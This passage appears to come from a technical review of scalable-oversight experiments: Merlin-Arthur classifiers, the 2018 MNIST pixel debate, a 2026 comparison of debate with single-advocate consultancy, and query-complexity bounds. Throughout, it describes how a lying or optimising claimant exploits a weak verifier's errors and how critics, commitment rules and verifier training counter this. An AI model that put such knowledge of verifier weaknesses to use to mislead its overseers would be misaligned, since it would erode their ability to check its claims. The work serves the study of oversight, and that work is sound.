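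Morgana was less help against misleading correlations in the training data. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, irrelevant details such as grey cubes were linked to particular classes during training but not in the final test. With three classes and no training images that broke these correlations, the Merlin-Arthur classifier's accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points between validation and test, compared with 3.7 for a similar concept-based classifier without Merlin and Morgana. When 5% of the training images broke the correlations, the drop was 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the other classifier. Morgana needs some counterexamples to exploit a false clue, though a few may be enough.

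Turan and colleagues do not calculate the theorem's limit on precision for their experiments because they have no estimates of κ or α. They also cannot measure precision directly, because two images almost never share the same selected values in a space of 10,000 continuous scores. They use the theory to motivate the method rather than to guarantee its results.

Their soundness figures also depend on how well one particular Morgana searches. This Morgana is a small neural network that picks 32 concepts in a single step, out of about 10⁹² possible selections. In the digit experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues also used a Morgana that ran a separate optimisation for every image. They note that it can find a new weakness in Arthur at once, whereas a network first needs further training. A claimant with a false answer and time to search would be closer to the optimising Morgana, so 99.94% may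 overstate how well Arthur would resist such a claimant.

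## Two opposed selectors: the pixel debate of 2018

Unlike Merlin and Morgana, the two opposed selectors in a debate choose evidence for the same case, so each can respond to what the other has shown. Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on MNIST's handwritten digits. An honest player and a liar see the whole image, and the verifier sees only the few pixels they reveal.

### The rules

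1. Each player names a digit. The honest player names the true one, and the liar picks any of the other nine.
2. The players take turns revealing one non-zero pixel, meaning a pixel with some ink in it, until the verifier has four or six.
3. The verifier, a small neural network, gives each of the ten digits a score, called a *logit*. The player whose digit has the higher logit wins, and the other eight logits don't count.

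The pixel debate is an evidence-only debate with a frozen verifier. Irving and colleagues had trained the verifier on random non-zero pixels, and it classified 48.2% of test images correctly from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. Its input contains the positions and brightness of the visible pixels, but not who revealed them or in what order.

In a game from Irving and colleagues' summary of the work, the image is a 5 and the liar claims that it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which looks much the same in both digits. The honest player responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the verifier chooses 5.

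The players were search programs rather than trained networks. An image with 150 non-zero pixels allows about 486 million sequences of four pixels and ten trillion sequences of six, so trying them all for every test image was impractical. Irving and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method familiar from Go programs. Before each move, the program plays 10,000 trial games, or rollouts, and uses the verifier to score the pixels at the end of each. A bonus steers the search towards pixels it has rarely tried:

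bonus = √(visits to the position) / (number of non-zero pixels × (1 + visits to this pixel))

The program then reveals the pixel it visited most often. Because it can run the verifier on any selection, it plays close to optimally against that verifier. The experiment therefore tests what the game rewards, but not whether a network could learn to play this well.

### Naming the lie in advance

For each image, the program played separate games for all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. Picking the best of nine noisy searches favours the liar, so Irving and colleagues averaged three games for each lie. (Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate is 1.2 points lower with six pixels and 1.4 points lower with four.)

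They also tested a version in which the liar doesn't name a digit. The verifier picks the digit with the highest of all ten logits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

| Pixels | First to move | Honest player wins, lie named in advance | Honest player wins, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
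| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

To see why commitment matters so much, suppose the image is a 5 and the honest player has one pixel left to reveal. One pixel would rule out a 6, and a different one would rule out a 3. If the liar has committed to 6, the honest player reveals the first pixel and wins. If the liar has not committed, it can still win with whichever digit the honest player leaves open. Commitment therefore lets the honest player answer each lie separately, instead of having to beat all nine with one sequence of pixels. It helped for a similar reason when the claimant had to list its six favourable readings in advance.

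### The advantage of moving second

The honest player did better when the liar moved first. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the honest player can win a four-pixel game by opening with pixel a and answering any reply b with a pixel c that depends on b. If the liar moves first and reveals b, the honest player can still reveal a, wait for the liar's next pixel, and then reveal c. Because the verifier ignores the order of the pixels, it sees four that would also have won the original game. Moving second is therefore never worse under perfect play, and it can be better because the second player sees more before each choice.

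Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove that the second player has this edge in *feature debate*, their general model of the game. The two sides take turns revealing N true features each, and the verifier updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as if nobody had selected the features. They suggest testing a debate protocol by swapping the order of play. If the swap changes the players' rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from reliable. In the pixel game, the swap changes the honest player's win rate by about 3 points when the liar commits. When the liar doesn't commit, the change is 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four.

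Irving and colleagues propose several ways to remove the advantage. The players could reveal evidence simultaneously, or play two debates with the order reversed. The verifier could also give the disadvantaged player extra points, like those the second player gets in Go.

### Why the best lies were 8 and 9

With random pixels, the verifier's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

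Irving and colleagues think this pattern is probably an artefact of the rule that players may reveal only non-zero pixels. Most of the ink in a 5 is in places where an 8 could also have ink, so revealing it does little to rule out an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is a blank spot where its loops would close, but the honest player isn't allowed to show one. Limiting what Merlin could show strengthened the guarantee on his evidence, but a limit can also exclude the evidence needed to refute a lie.

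### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. For the digits, they suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than a falsehood. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the MNIST results promising but asks whether the assumption holds when statements are harder to check than pixels.

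Kovařík and Carey's model shows what the hypothesis requires in a simple case. If the features are independent given the answer, their effects on the verifier's log-odds add up. Each side then reveals its strongest features, and the order of play makes no difference:

final log-odds for the truth = prior log-odds + (the truth's N strongest features) − (the lie's N strongest features)

In the ten-readings example, every reading was equally strong, so two readings from each side usually cancelled out. Pixels vary in strength, so the truthful side can win even when both sides reveal the same number. But if each side can reveal only a few, the truthful side needs strong individual pixels as well as more evidence in total. Suppose six pixels each favour the truth by 1 bit of log-odds, two each favour the lie by 2 bits, and the rest are irrelevant. If the two answers start out equally likely, the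 full image favours the truth by 2 bits, or odds of 4 to 1. With two pixels from each side, the verifier favours the lie by 4 to 1. The truth wins only if each side can reveal at least five pixels.

The hypothesis can also fail because the truth takes more evidence to establish. Kovařík and Carey consider a claim that K features all equal 1, where each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If K is 4 and each side has two reveals, an honest player defending a true claim can show only two of the four features. The liar shows irrelevant features, and the verifier gives the true claim a probability of 1/4. In another of their examples, the liar reveals a feature that looks damning unless the verifier also sees a second feature that cancels it. The honest player has to use a turn to reveal the second feature, and with enough such distractions it runs out of turns. These failures don't occur if the answer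 depends on no more features than the honest player can reveal.

An experiment with text gives mixed evidence on whether the truth is easier to support. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained an agent to pick the sentence from a passage that best supports an assigned answer, right or wrong. People answered a multiple-choice question after reading only that sentence. The questions came from two sets of English exams, RACE (written passages) and DREAM (dialogues). The table shows how often people chose the agent's answer, and how much the sentence multiplied the odds of their choosing it.

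| Exam | Agent's answer | No sentence | Agent's sentence | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Right | 52.5% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| RACE | Wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% | 2.4 |
| DREAM | Right | 43.3% | 77.3% | 4.5 |
| DREAM | Wrong | 28.4% | 36.3% | 1.4 |

On RACE, the agent persuaded people more than twice as often when its answer was right, but most of that gap existed before they read any evidence. The sentence it selected helped right and wrong answers by similar factors. On DREAM, the selected sentence helped right answers much more than wrong ones. Only one agent chose evidence in this test, so the test measures how easy it is to support the truth but not how easy it is to refute a lie.

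### What the comparison left open

With six pixels, the verifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% in debate. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the verifier's task also changed, from picking the right digit out of ten to comparing only two. The liar could choose any of the nine wrong digits, which makes up for only part of this difference because the honest player can choose different pixels against each lie.

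The version without commitment is a closer comparison because the verifier chooses among all ten digits in both the debate and the baseline. In that version, debate raised accuracy by 15.0 points with six pixels, about half of the headline gain, and by 11.5 points with four pixels, just under a third of it. A fairer baseline for the committed version would have the liar name a digit before the pixels are drawn at random, and the verifier would compare only the two named digits.

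Random pixels are also a weak baseline. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a similar frozen verifier recognised 60.6% of MNIST digits from one random selection of four cells. Averaging its predictions over all 58,905 selections raised this to 93.5%. Averaging requires far more of the image than the verifier's budget allows, but a claimant that sees the whole image could use it to decide which digit to name, without an opponent. The 2018 experiment had no condition with only one advocate, which the later image study added, and none in which the verifier chose its own pixels by information gain. It therefore shows that this verifier did better with pixels from two opposed selectors than with random pixels, but not that the opposition caused the improvement.

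Another limitation is that one player was honest by design, unlike in the debate that Irving and colleagues propose. They reason that if the honest player beats every liar, a player that only wants to win should tell the truth. With six pixels and commitment, the best lie still won 11.1% of the time, and in those cases a player free to choose could gain by lying. The verifier also never faced a case in which both players were wrong, which could happen if the strong models were mistaken.

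Finally, Irving and colleagues froze the verifier because training it together with the players would assume "knowledge of the truth at game time". Someone would have to give it the correct answer after each debate, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has that answer.

*AI Safety via Debate* took the idea of training the verifier first from *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), which used it for a different purpose, to stop a teacher network and a student network from inventing a code. In one task, the teacher had to convey the position of a rectangle by showing two points. When the networks trained together, the student learned to find the rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. When the student first trained on random points inside rectangles and then stayed fixed, the teacher learned to show points close to opposite corners.

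Freezing the verifier prevents such codes, but it also means the verifier can't adjust for the liar's selection. The honest player may therefore help mainly by offsetting this weakness. A verifier trained within the protocol could learn to avoid the weakness by itself, so the later image study tests both kinds of verifier.

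## Debate against a single advocate on the same budget

The 2026 image study added consultancy, in which a claimant works without a critic, a condition the 2018 experiment lacked. It gave consultancy and debate the same four-cell budget, first with a frozen verifier and then with verifiers trained under each protocol. Debate produced much better claims than consultancy when the verifier was frozen, but training the verifier removed almost all of this advantage.

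### Images, selectors and the value of a claim

The researchers used three image collections with ten classes each: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a *whitened* version of each collection, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A linear classifier can do no better than chance on the whitened images, so the verifier has to rely on more complicated patterns. Whitening an image requires knowing its class, so nobody could whiten a new image whose class is in question. Whitening may also leave traces of the class, since a network that saw full images recognised 97.0% of the whitened clothing but only 90.5% of the originals.

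The claimant and the critic are search programs, as in 2018. With the frozen verifier, they examine every possible selection and play perfectly against it. Let p(c | S) be the probability that the verifier gives class c after seeing the cells in S. In consultancy, the claimant picks the class and the four cells that make p(c | S) as high as possible. In a two-turn debate, the claimant reveals a pair of cells A and the critic replies with a pair B, so the value of claiming class c is

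v(c) = max over A of ( min over B of p(c | A and B) )

The claimant names the class with the highest value. The claimant can choose from 630 pairs of cells, and the critic has 561 possible replies to each, which makes 353,430 possible plays. The experiments also included a four-turn version, in which the two sides take turns choosing one cell at a time.

Suppose the image is a 7, but one unusual combination of four cells makes the verifier 99% sure that it is a 1. The best four cells for a 7 make it only 97% sure, so a claimant working alone names 1. In a debate, the claimant chooses only two of the four cells and the critic chooses the other two. If the claimant names 1, the critic's cells break up the unusual combination, and the verifier's confidence in the claim might fall to 30%. If it names 7, confidence might fall only to 60%, because many combinations support a 7. The claimant therefore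 does better by naming 7, which is true, although the verifier ends up less confident than in consultancy.

### Results with the frozen verifier

In the table, *ensemble* means averaging the frozen verifier's probabilities over all 58,905 selections and choosing the class with the highest average. The *oracle* picks the four cells that make the verifier most confident in the class that a network predicts from the full image. All figures are percentages, and the debates have two turns.

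| Images | Random cells, verifier | Consultancy, claim and verifier | Debate, claim | Debate, verifier | Ensemble | Oracle, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 96.8 |
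| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 49.1 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 67.4 |

Consultancy has one figure per row because the claimant always names the class its chosen cells lead the verifier to. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the verifier was less accurate with the claimant's cells (50.6%) than with random ones (55.6%).

Debate raised claim accuracy on all six collections, by 4.8 to 22.7 percentage points. Four-turn debates gave results within 0.4 points of these. But debate improved the verifier's own decisions much less. Verifier accuracy rose by 11.5 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST and by less than 4 on four other collections, and fell by 1.6 on MNIST.

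Debate's large gain is therefore in the measure that matters for training a claimant. These results give much less reason to add a critic to catch false statements when the model is in use, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) treats as a separate goal.

The oracle can use four cells to lead the frozen verifier to the right class almost as often as a stronger network reaches it from the full image. This doesn't show that the four cells prove the answer, because other selections can often lead the same verifier to a wrong class. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the oracle could lead the verifier to the right class for 96.8% of images, but for about half of all images the most persuasive selection supported a wrong class.

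The ensemble uses every cell, which far exceeds the verifier's budget, but it shows how much information is spread across the picture and how much of it a single random selection misses. It also predicts what a claimant will do under a protocol that picks cells at random.

### Limiting how hard the claimant optimises

A perfect search finds whatever errors the verifier has, so the researchers also tested claimants that search less hard. They used *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions considered safe, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring action as an ordinary optimiser does. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the safe distribution.

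Suppose ten of the 58,905 selections would mislead the verifier about some image. A random draw picks one of them 0.017% of the time, while an optimiser may pick one every time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% (589 selections) picks one at most 1.7% of the time.

In quantilized consultancy, the claimant scores all the selections for each class by how strongly they convince the verifier. It averages the top k scores for each class, names the class with the highest average, and shows the verifier a random selection from that class's top k. Setting k to 1 gives ordinary consultancy. Setting k to 58,905 makes the evidence completely random, and the claimant then names the ensemble's class. In quantilized debate, each player picks at random among its k best moves. The researchers did not randomise the choice of class, since that would have pushed claim accuracy towards 10%, the accuracy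 of a blind guess.

As the claimant optimised harder, consultancy's claim accuracy fell almost steadily from the ensemble's level, by a total of 3.1 points on MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. No intermediate setting beat fully random evidence by more than 0.17 points. Debate's accuracy stayed close to the ensemble's throughout, ending between 4.0 points below it and 1.8 points above it at full optimisation.

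On five of the six collections, verifier accuracy first rose as the claimant got better at finding informative cells, then fell once the claimant began to exploit the verifier's errors. Accuracy peaked when the claimant was 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On MNIST, it kept rising until the claimant reached full strength. Some selection by an interested party therefore helped this verifier, even though it treated the evidence as randomly chosen.

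Comparing the protocols at full strength favours debate, because only consultancy degrades badly at that setting. The next table therefore shows each protocol at its best setting for each measure. The claimant and critic are equally strong, and debate uses the better of its two lengths.

| Images | Claim, consultancy | Claim, debate | Verifier, consultancy | Verifier, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
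| MNIST | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.6 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 44.4 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 44.9 | 35.9 | 33.3 |

Debate's lead in claim accuracy shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.9 points, and consultancy's verifier is more accurate than debate's on four of the six collections.

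However, this comparison favours consultancy. A designer would need labelled cases to find the best setting and a way to stop a capable claimant from searching harder than that setting allows. The best setting for claims is also close to random evidence, while the best one for the verifier is near full strength, so no single setting achieves the results in both columns. Debate needs less tuning, since moving from its best setting to full strength lowered its claim accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

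Accuracy also depends on the two sides' relative strength. A stronger critic generally made the claims slightly more accurate but the verifier less accurate, because more of the evidence the verifier saw was chosen to undermine the claim. A stronger claimant made the verifier more accurate. In debate, the verifier was most accurate when a nearly perfect claimant faced a much weaker critic, which is close to consultancy.

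### Random evidence after the claim

The ensemble's results suggest a simpler protocol. The claimant names a class, the verifier then draws four cells at random, and the claimant's reward is the probability the verifier assigns to that class. Because the claimant can't choose or predict the cells, it does best by naming the class with the highest average probability over all selections, which is the ensemble's class. On MNIST, that class is right 93.5% of the time, although the verifier classifies only 60.6% of the images correctly from its four cells.

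A weak check can produce accurate claims if the claimant has to commit first and the check's errors average out. A more capable claimant only gets better at predicting the average. With the frozen verifier, this protocol would come within about 4 points of full-strength debate on every collection, without a critic. It is little help to someone judging a single claim, because that person sees only one random selection.

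The protocol works on these images because the true class usually has the highest average. The researchers doubt that this holds in general. Random lines from a book, for example, rarely help answer a specific question about it. Readers who see only such lines may lean towards the same wrong answer, and averaging doesn't remove an error that most selections share.

### Training the verifier on what the protocol shows

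The researchers trained new verifiers within each protocol so that the verifier could adapt to the selection. At every step, the claimant and critic search for their best play against the current verifier. The verifier receives the resulting four cells and predicts the class, and training adjusts its weights to give the true class a higher probability. The claimant and critic then search again against the updated verifier.

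These selectors could not examine every selection because the verifier changed at each step, so each protocol allowed 1,296 evaluations per image. In consultancy, the claimant tried 1,296 random selections of four cells. In two-turn debate, the claimant tried 36 pairs of cells, with 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, each side tried six cells per turn.

The researchers also varied what the critic had to do:

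- Under the *asymmetric* rule, the critic names no class and simply tries to lower the verifier's score for the claimant's class.
- Under the *symmetric* rule, the critic names a class on its first turn, and the claimant's payoff is its lead over that class in the verifier's scores.
- Under the *late-commitment* rule, the payoff is the same, but the critic names its class only after both sides have revealed all their cells.

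The next table shows the reported claim accuracy on MNIST and whitened Fashion-MNIST when the verifier could see which classes the players had named.

| Protocol | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Debate, asymmetric, two turns | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| Debate, symmetric, two turns | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Debate, late commitment, two turns | 94.1 | 75.5 |
| Debate, asymmetric, four turns | 88.9 | 65.5 |
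| Debate, symmetric, four turns | 88.3 | 67.5 |
| Debate, late commitment, four turns | 88.8 | 66.8 |

The best debate came within half a point of consultancy on MNIST and beat it by less than a point on whitened Fashion-MNIST. With one trained verifier per condition, differences this small may be due to chance.

Verifier accuracy was almost identical to claim accuracy in every row, so the verifiers had mostly learned to accept the claim. Accepting most claims was a good policy because the verifiers still penalised enough false ones to make lying unprofitable on most images. A verifier that accepted every claim would give the claimant no reason to name the true class.

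On whitened Fashion-MNIST, training the verifier helped about as much as adding a critic. Claim accuracy under consultancy was 50.6% with the frozen verifier. Adding a critic raised it to 73.3%, and training the verifier without a critic raised it to 75.5%. The search used against the trained verifier was weaker, covering only 2.2% of the possible selections, so training may not account for the whole increase.

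The weaker search looks less important in light of a further experiment, in which the researchers varied how many selections the claimant could try while its verifier trained. Claim accuracy rose from 73.6% with 324 selections to 76.6% with 1,296 on whitened Fashion-MNIST, and from 44.9% with 144 to 47.0% with 1,296 on CIFAR-10. With the frozen verifier, searching harder had made claims worse. Once the verifier had adapted to the selection, the claimant's extra searching seems to have produced better evidence, although the experiment did not test a search of all 58,905 selections.

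The same experiment included a new ensemble, built from a verifier with the same architecture but trained on random cells. It reached 64.6% on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 12 points below consultancy. So four cells chosen by an interested party led to better claims than an average over the whole image, which is possible under the theory of selected evidence when the verifier knows how the selector chooses. On CIFAR-10, consultancy's advantage was less than a point.

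A code like the one between Merlin and Arthur is unlikely to explain the gain. The claimant is rewarded according to the verifier's score, whether or not its claim is true. If certain cell positions came to signal "trouser" regardless of their contents, the claimant could also use them for a picture of a shoe. Training the verifier on the true class would then teach it to ignore the code.

The researchers had no clear explanation for the poor results of four-turn debate. The limited search may be part of the reason, since six candidates per turn often won't include a good cell. With the frozen verifier and a complete search, four turns did about as well as two.

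### Knowing who revealed each cell

If debate works through its adversarial structure, the verifier should perform better when its input shows which side revealed each cell. The researchers tested this with *shuffled controls*. An ordinary debate verifier receives each side's cells through separate inputs, while a control verifier receives cells that were selected in the same way but then shuffled, so its input doesn't show which side chose each one.

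The controls did much worse when the verifier could not see the claim. On MNIST under the asymmetric rule, verifier accuracy was 92.3% with two turns of debate, compared with 87.0% for the control. With four turns, it was 85.2%, compared with 73.7% for the control. But consultancy reached 95.8% in the same setting, so even a verifier that knew who had revealed each cell did better without a critic.

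The gap could also have a less interesting explanation. A verifier that can tell which cells are the claimant's can often guess which class the claimant supports. It can then gain by recovering the hidden claim, without weighing one side's evidence against the other's.

The results with a visible claim support this explanation. The debate verifiers were more accurate than their controls in nine of twelve comparisons, but the differences ranged from 2.4 points worse to 1.8 points better and averaged only 0.3. Once the verifier knew the claim, knowing who had revealed each cell improved accuracy very little. The verifiers that saw the claim also had a smaller image-processing network, so seeing the claim was not the only difference between the two sets of verifiers.

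### When both sides name the same answer

Under the symmetric rule, if the claimant names a class that no rival can beat, the critic's best move is to name the same class. The difference between the two scores is then zero whatever the players reveal, so neither has a reason to choose informative cells.

This happened often on MNIST. With two turns and a verifier that could not see the claim, the claimant named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the verifier recognised only 58.4% of digits, slightly fewer than the frozen verifier recognised from random cells. The threat of a rival answer kept the claimant accurate, but the evidence became useless. Letting the verifier see the claim raised its accuracy to 94.0%, but anyone checking the claim against the four cells would still have little to go on.

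Requiring different answers would close the loophole when there are ten fixed classes. The requirement is harder to enforce with open-ended questions, where someone would have to decide whether two differently worded answers disagree. It would also force a critic to argue for something false whenever the claimant is right.

The late-commitment rule lets the critic agree, but only after all four cells are revealed. The claimant has to choose its cells before the critic decides whether to agree, so it has to reveal cells on which its class beats every rival. The critic has to look for cells that would put some rival ahead. On MNIST with two turns and a hidden claim, the rule raised verifier accuracy from 58.4% to 87.8%.

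The asymmetric rule did better still on that test, at 92.3%. The researchers nevertheless recommend trying late commitment in more realistic debates, because a critic that never has to defend an alternative can attack without risk and make the verifier doubt good claims too much. Their image results do not show that this problem outweighs the asymmetric rule's advantage.

### Training the verifier only to accept or reject

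All the verifiers described so far name a class. The researchers also trained one set to judge only whether the claim is correct, but this failed. Ten of the thirteen verifiers ended with claim accuracy between 9.8% and 10.3%, the same as blind guessing, and the best of the other three reached 20.4%. Meanwhile, the verifiers' training loss fell steadily.

A likely reason is that a verifier can do this job well even when the claims are worthless. If nine claims in ten are false, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, and its training doesn't penalise it for failing to elicit true ones. A verifier that has to name the class must still choose among nine other classes after rejecting a false claim. Its training therefore keeps pushing it to give the true class a high score, and the claimant can get that score by claiming the true class.

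A verifier that chooses its own queries is more efficient when it asks only whether the claim is true. But using that question to train a claimant gave the worst results in the study. A designer can use a different target for each purpose, so a verifier could learn to predict the full answer and still choose its queries by what they reveal about the claim.

Predicting the full answer is hard when there are too many possible answers to list. The researchers suggest asking the verifier for the probability that each side's answer is correct and training it by reinforcement learning, but they have not tested this.

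### Is the critic only a safeguard?

The researchers conclude that in their experiments the critic mainly stops the claimant from exploiting a flawed verifier. The evidence fits this, since debate had a large advantage only over a full-strength claimant facing a frozen verifier, and either random evidence or a trained verifier removed most of that advantage. If debate also helped a verifier reach conclusions that no single advocate could establish, some of its advantage should have remained once the verifier was trained.

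Debate had little room to improve on consultancy on MNIST, where trained consultancy was already right 94.4% of the time and a network with the full image reached 99.2%. The researchers advise checking whether the best strategy in consultancy is dishonest before testing whether debate makes it more honest. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, consultancy trailed the full-image network by more than 20 points, but debate did not close that gap either.

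The equal budget may also handicap debate. The critic chooses half the cells to lower the verifier's confidence in the claim, so a claimant with a true answer has only two cells to support it. In the ten-readings example, the same even split left the verifier almost guessing. The researchers suggest giving the claimant three cells and the critic one. They reject a larger total budget for debate, because a protocol that needs more evidence to reach the same accuracy is not better. The two-turn results could even favour debate, since claims were as accurate with two supporting cells and two opposing ones as with four supporting cells.

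The limited search could have hidden a real advantage as well. In two-turn debate, the claimant tried only 36 of 630 pairs, and the critic only 36 of 561 replies. A critic that misses the one damaging reply lets a false claim through. The same number of evaluations also gives the claimant less choice in debate, where it picks its evidence from 36 candidates, than in consultancy, where it picks from 1,296. When the researchers gave both protocols 144 evaluations on CIFAR-10, two-turn debate led consultancy by 46.0% to 44.9%, a difference they estimate is not statistically significant.

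Small networks may also be unable to use a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate between language models improved on consultancy when the judge was above a threshold of capability. The players made no arguments to the image verifiers, which could not have followed them.

The researchers tested a minimal substitute for arguments. Each player could attach one bit to every cell it revealed, and the verifier could learn what the bits meant. This changed claim accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.4 points. The players used the bits and the verifiers responded to them, but in the debates the claimant's bits mostly repeated the class it had already named. The result shows that an extra channel is not automatically useful, but it is weak evidence about debates in words, because four bits cannot carry much of an argument.

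Even if the critic is only a safeguard, it may still be valuable for preventing the verifier's errors, especially when designers can correct few of them. Designers can't train a verifier within the protocol on questions whose answers nobody knows. A human supervisor can learn something about how advocates select evidence but will keep some errors that a capable claimant could find, so they fall somewhere between the frozen verifier and the trained one.

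### No direct comparison with information gain

No published experiment appears to test both information-gain selection and debate with the same verifier and budget. In the image study, the verifier never picks its own cells, and AFABench has neither a claimant nor a critic.

Results from separate experiments can't fill this gap. Feng and colleagues reached 49.8% on Fashion-MNIST with four planned looks, while the image study's frozen verifier reached 66.7% with four random ones. This difference doesn't show that random selection is better than planning, because Feng and colleagues revealed one pixel per look, while each of the study's cells contains several.

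The direct comparison would not be hard to run. The researchers have published the frozen verifier's probabilities for every four-cell selection on the test images, so anyone with a selection rule could look up how accurate the verifier would be with the cells the rule picks. An information-gain rule would need a second network that can make predictions from fewer than four cells, because it scores each cell before the verifier has seen the rest. On MNIST, the rule would have to raise verifier accuracy from 60.6% with random cells to about 90% to match consultancy and debate at full strength.

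The frozen verifier's main weakness should matter less in such a test, because the verifier picks the cells itself without having seen the whole image. It may still pick uninformative ones.

Good queries for the verifier could nevertheless make the claimant less accurate. If the verifier picks its cells by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the claim, a capable claimant, like the contractor in the earlier example, can predict the cells and name the class the verifier will infer from them. Claim accuracy then equals verifier accuracy. If the rule made the verifier right on 85% of MNIST images, the claims would also be right 85% of the time, compared with 93.5% for random cells, which the claimant can't predict. An experiment comparing information gain with debate would therefore need to report both claim accuracy and verifier accuracy, and include a version in which the verifier picks some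 cells at random.

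## What a few queries can settle in principle

A program has sixteen modules. There is an even chance that exactly one is faulty, and otherwise they all work. A claimant that knows the state of every module says there is no fault, and the verifier may inspect four modules.

If the verifier picks the modules itself, information gain can't guide it, because every module it has not yet inspected has the same score (0.03 bits for the first inspection). With four inspections, it finds an existing fault one time in four. When it finds nothing, the probability that there is no fault rises only from 50% to 57%, but that is enough for it to accept the claim. It is therefore right on every program without a fault and on a quarter of those with one, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

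If the claimant picks the modules to inspect, it shows four working ones whether or not another is faulty, so the verifier can only guess. If a critic picks, the verifier needs only one inspection to be right every time. The critic shows the faulty module if there is one, so if it shows a working one, the claim is true.

If the claim is "there is a fault", the claimant can prove it by choosing one faulty module to inspect. A critic who chose the inspections alone would show only working modules.

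| Who picks | Accuracy on "there is no fault" | Accuracy on "there is a fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, four inspections | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Claimant, up to four | 50% | 100%, after one |
| Critic, up to four | 100%, after one | 50% |

These figures assume that the claimant and the critic never overlook a fault. If the critic misses one fault in ten, the verifier accepts some false claims of "no fault" and its accuracy falls to 95%. If the claimant misses a fault, the verifier can reject a true claim of "there is a fault", but the miss can't make it accept a false one.

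### Finding a proof and recognising one

Complexity theorists have separate measures for a verifier that searches alone and one that has a guide. A case can be written as a string x of n bits, with f(x) = 1 if the answer is yes and f(x) = 0 if it is no. The *decision-tree complexity* D(f) is the number of queries a verifier needs in the worst case to be certain of the answer, using the best plan, where each query may depend on earlier results.

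A *certificate* is a set of bits that settles the answer, because every case with the same values in those positions has the same answer. C₁(f) is the number of bits needed to certify the hardest yes-case, and C₀(f) is the number needed for the hardest no-case. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys how these measures relate.

For the question "is any module faulty?", C₁ is 1, and C₀ and D are both 16. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, prove results of this kind by imagining an adversary who decides the values as the verifier asks for them. Here the adversary answers "working" to the first fifteen queries, so the answer still depends on the last module. Tolerating errors helps only moderately, since a verifier that needs to be right only two times in three, whatever the case, still needs eight inspections.

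Their other example is whether a network connects all its sites. With 20 sites there are 190 possible links, and a verifier working alone may have to check every one. Someone who knows the network can prove it is connected by showing 19 links that join all the sites. To prove it is disconnected, they must show that every possible link between two groups of sites is missing, which can take 100 queries.

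The measures satisfy a simple inequality:

D(f) ≤ C₀(f) × C₁(f)

*Boolean Function Complexity Measures* (Cai and Langley, 2020) gives a short proof. Any certificate for "yes" and any certificate for "no" must share a position where they require different values, since otherwise some case would match both. The verifier picks a possible "no" certificate that fits what it has seen and queries all its positions, at most C₀ of them. If the values match, the answer is no. If they don't, the verifier has still learned at least one bit of every possible "yes" certificate. After at most C₁ rounds, those certificates have no unknown bits left.

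If four bits are always enough to prove either answer, a verifier working alone needs at most 16 queries, the square of four, even if the case has a million features. Some problems require the full square. Suppose a product passes if each of ten groups of ten tests contains at least one success. Ten successes, one from each group, prove that it passes, and ten failures in one group prove that it fails, but a verifier choosing its own queries may need all 100 results.

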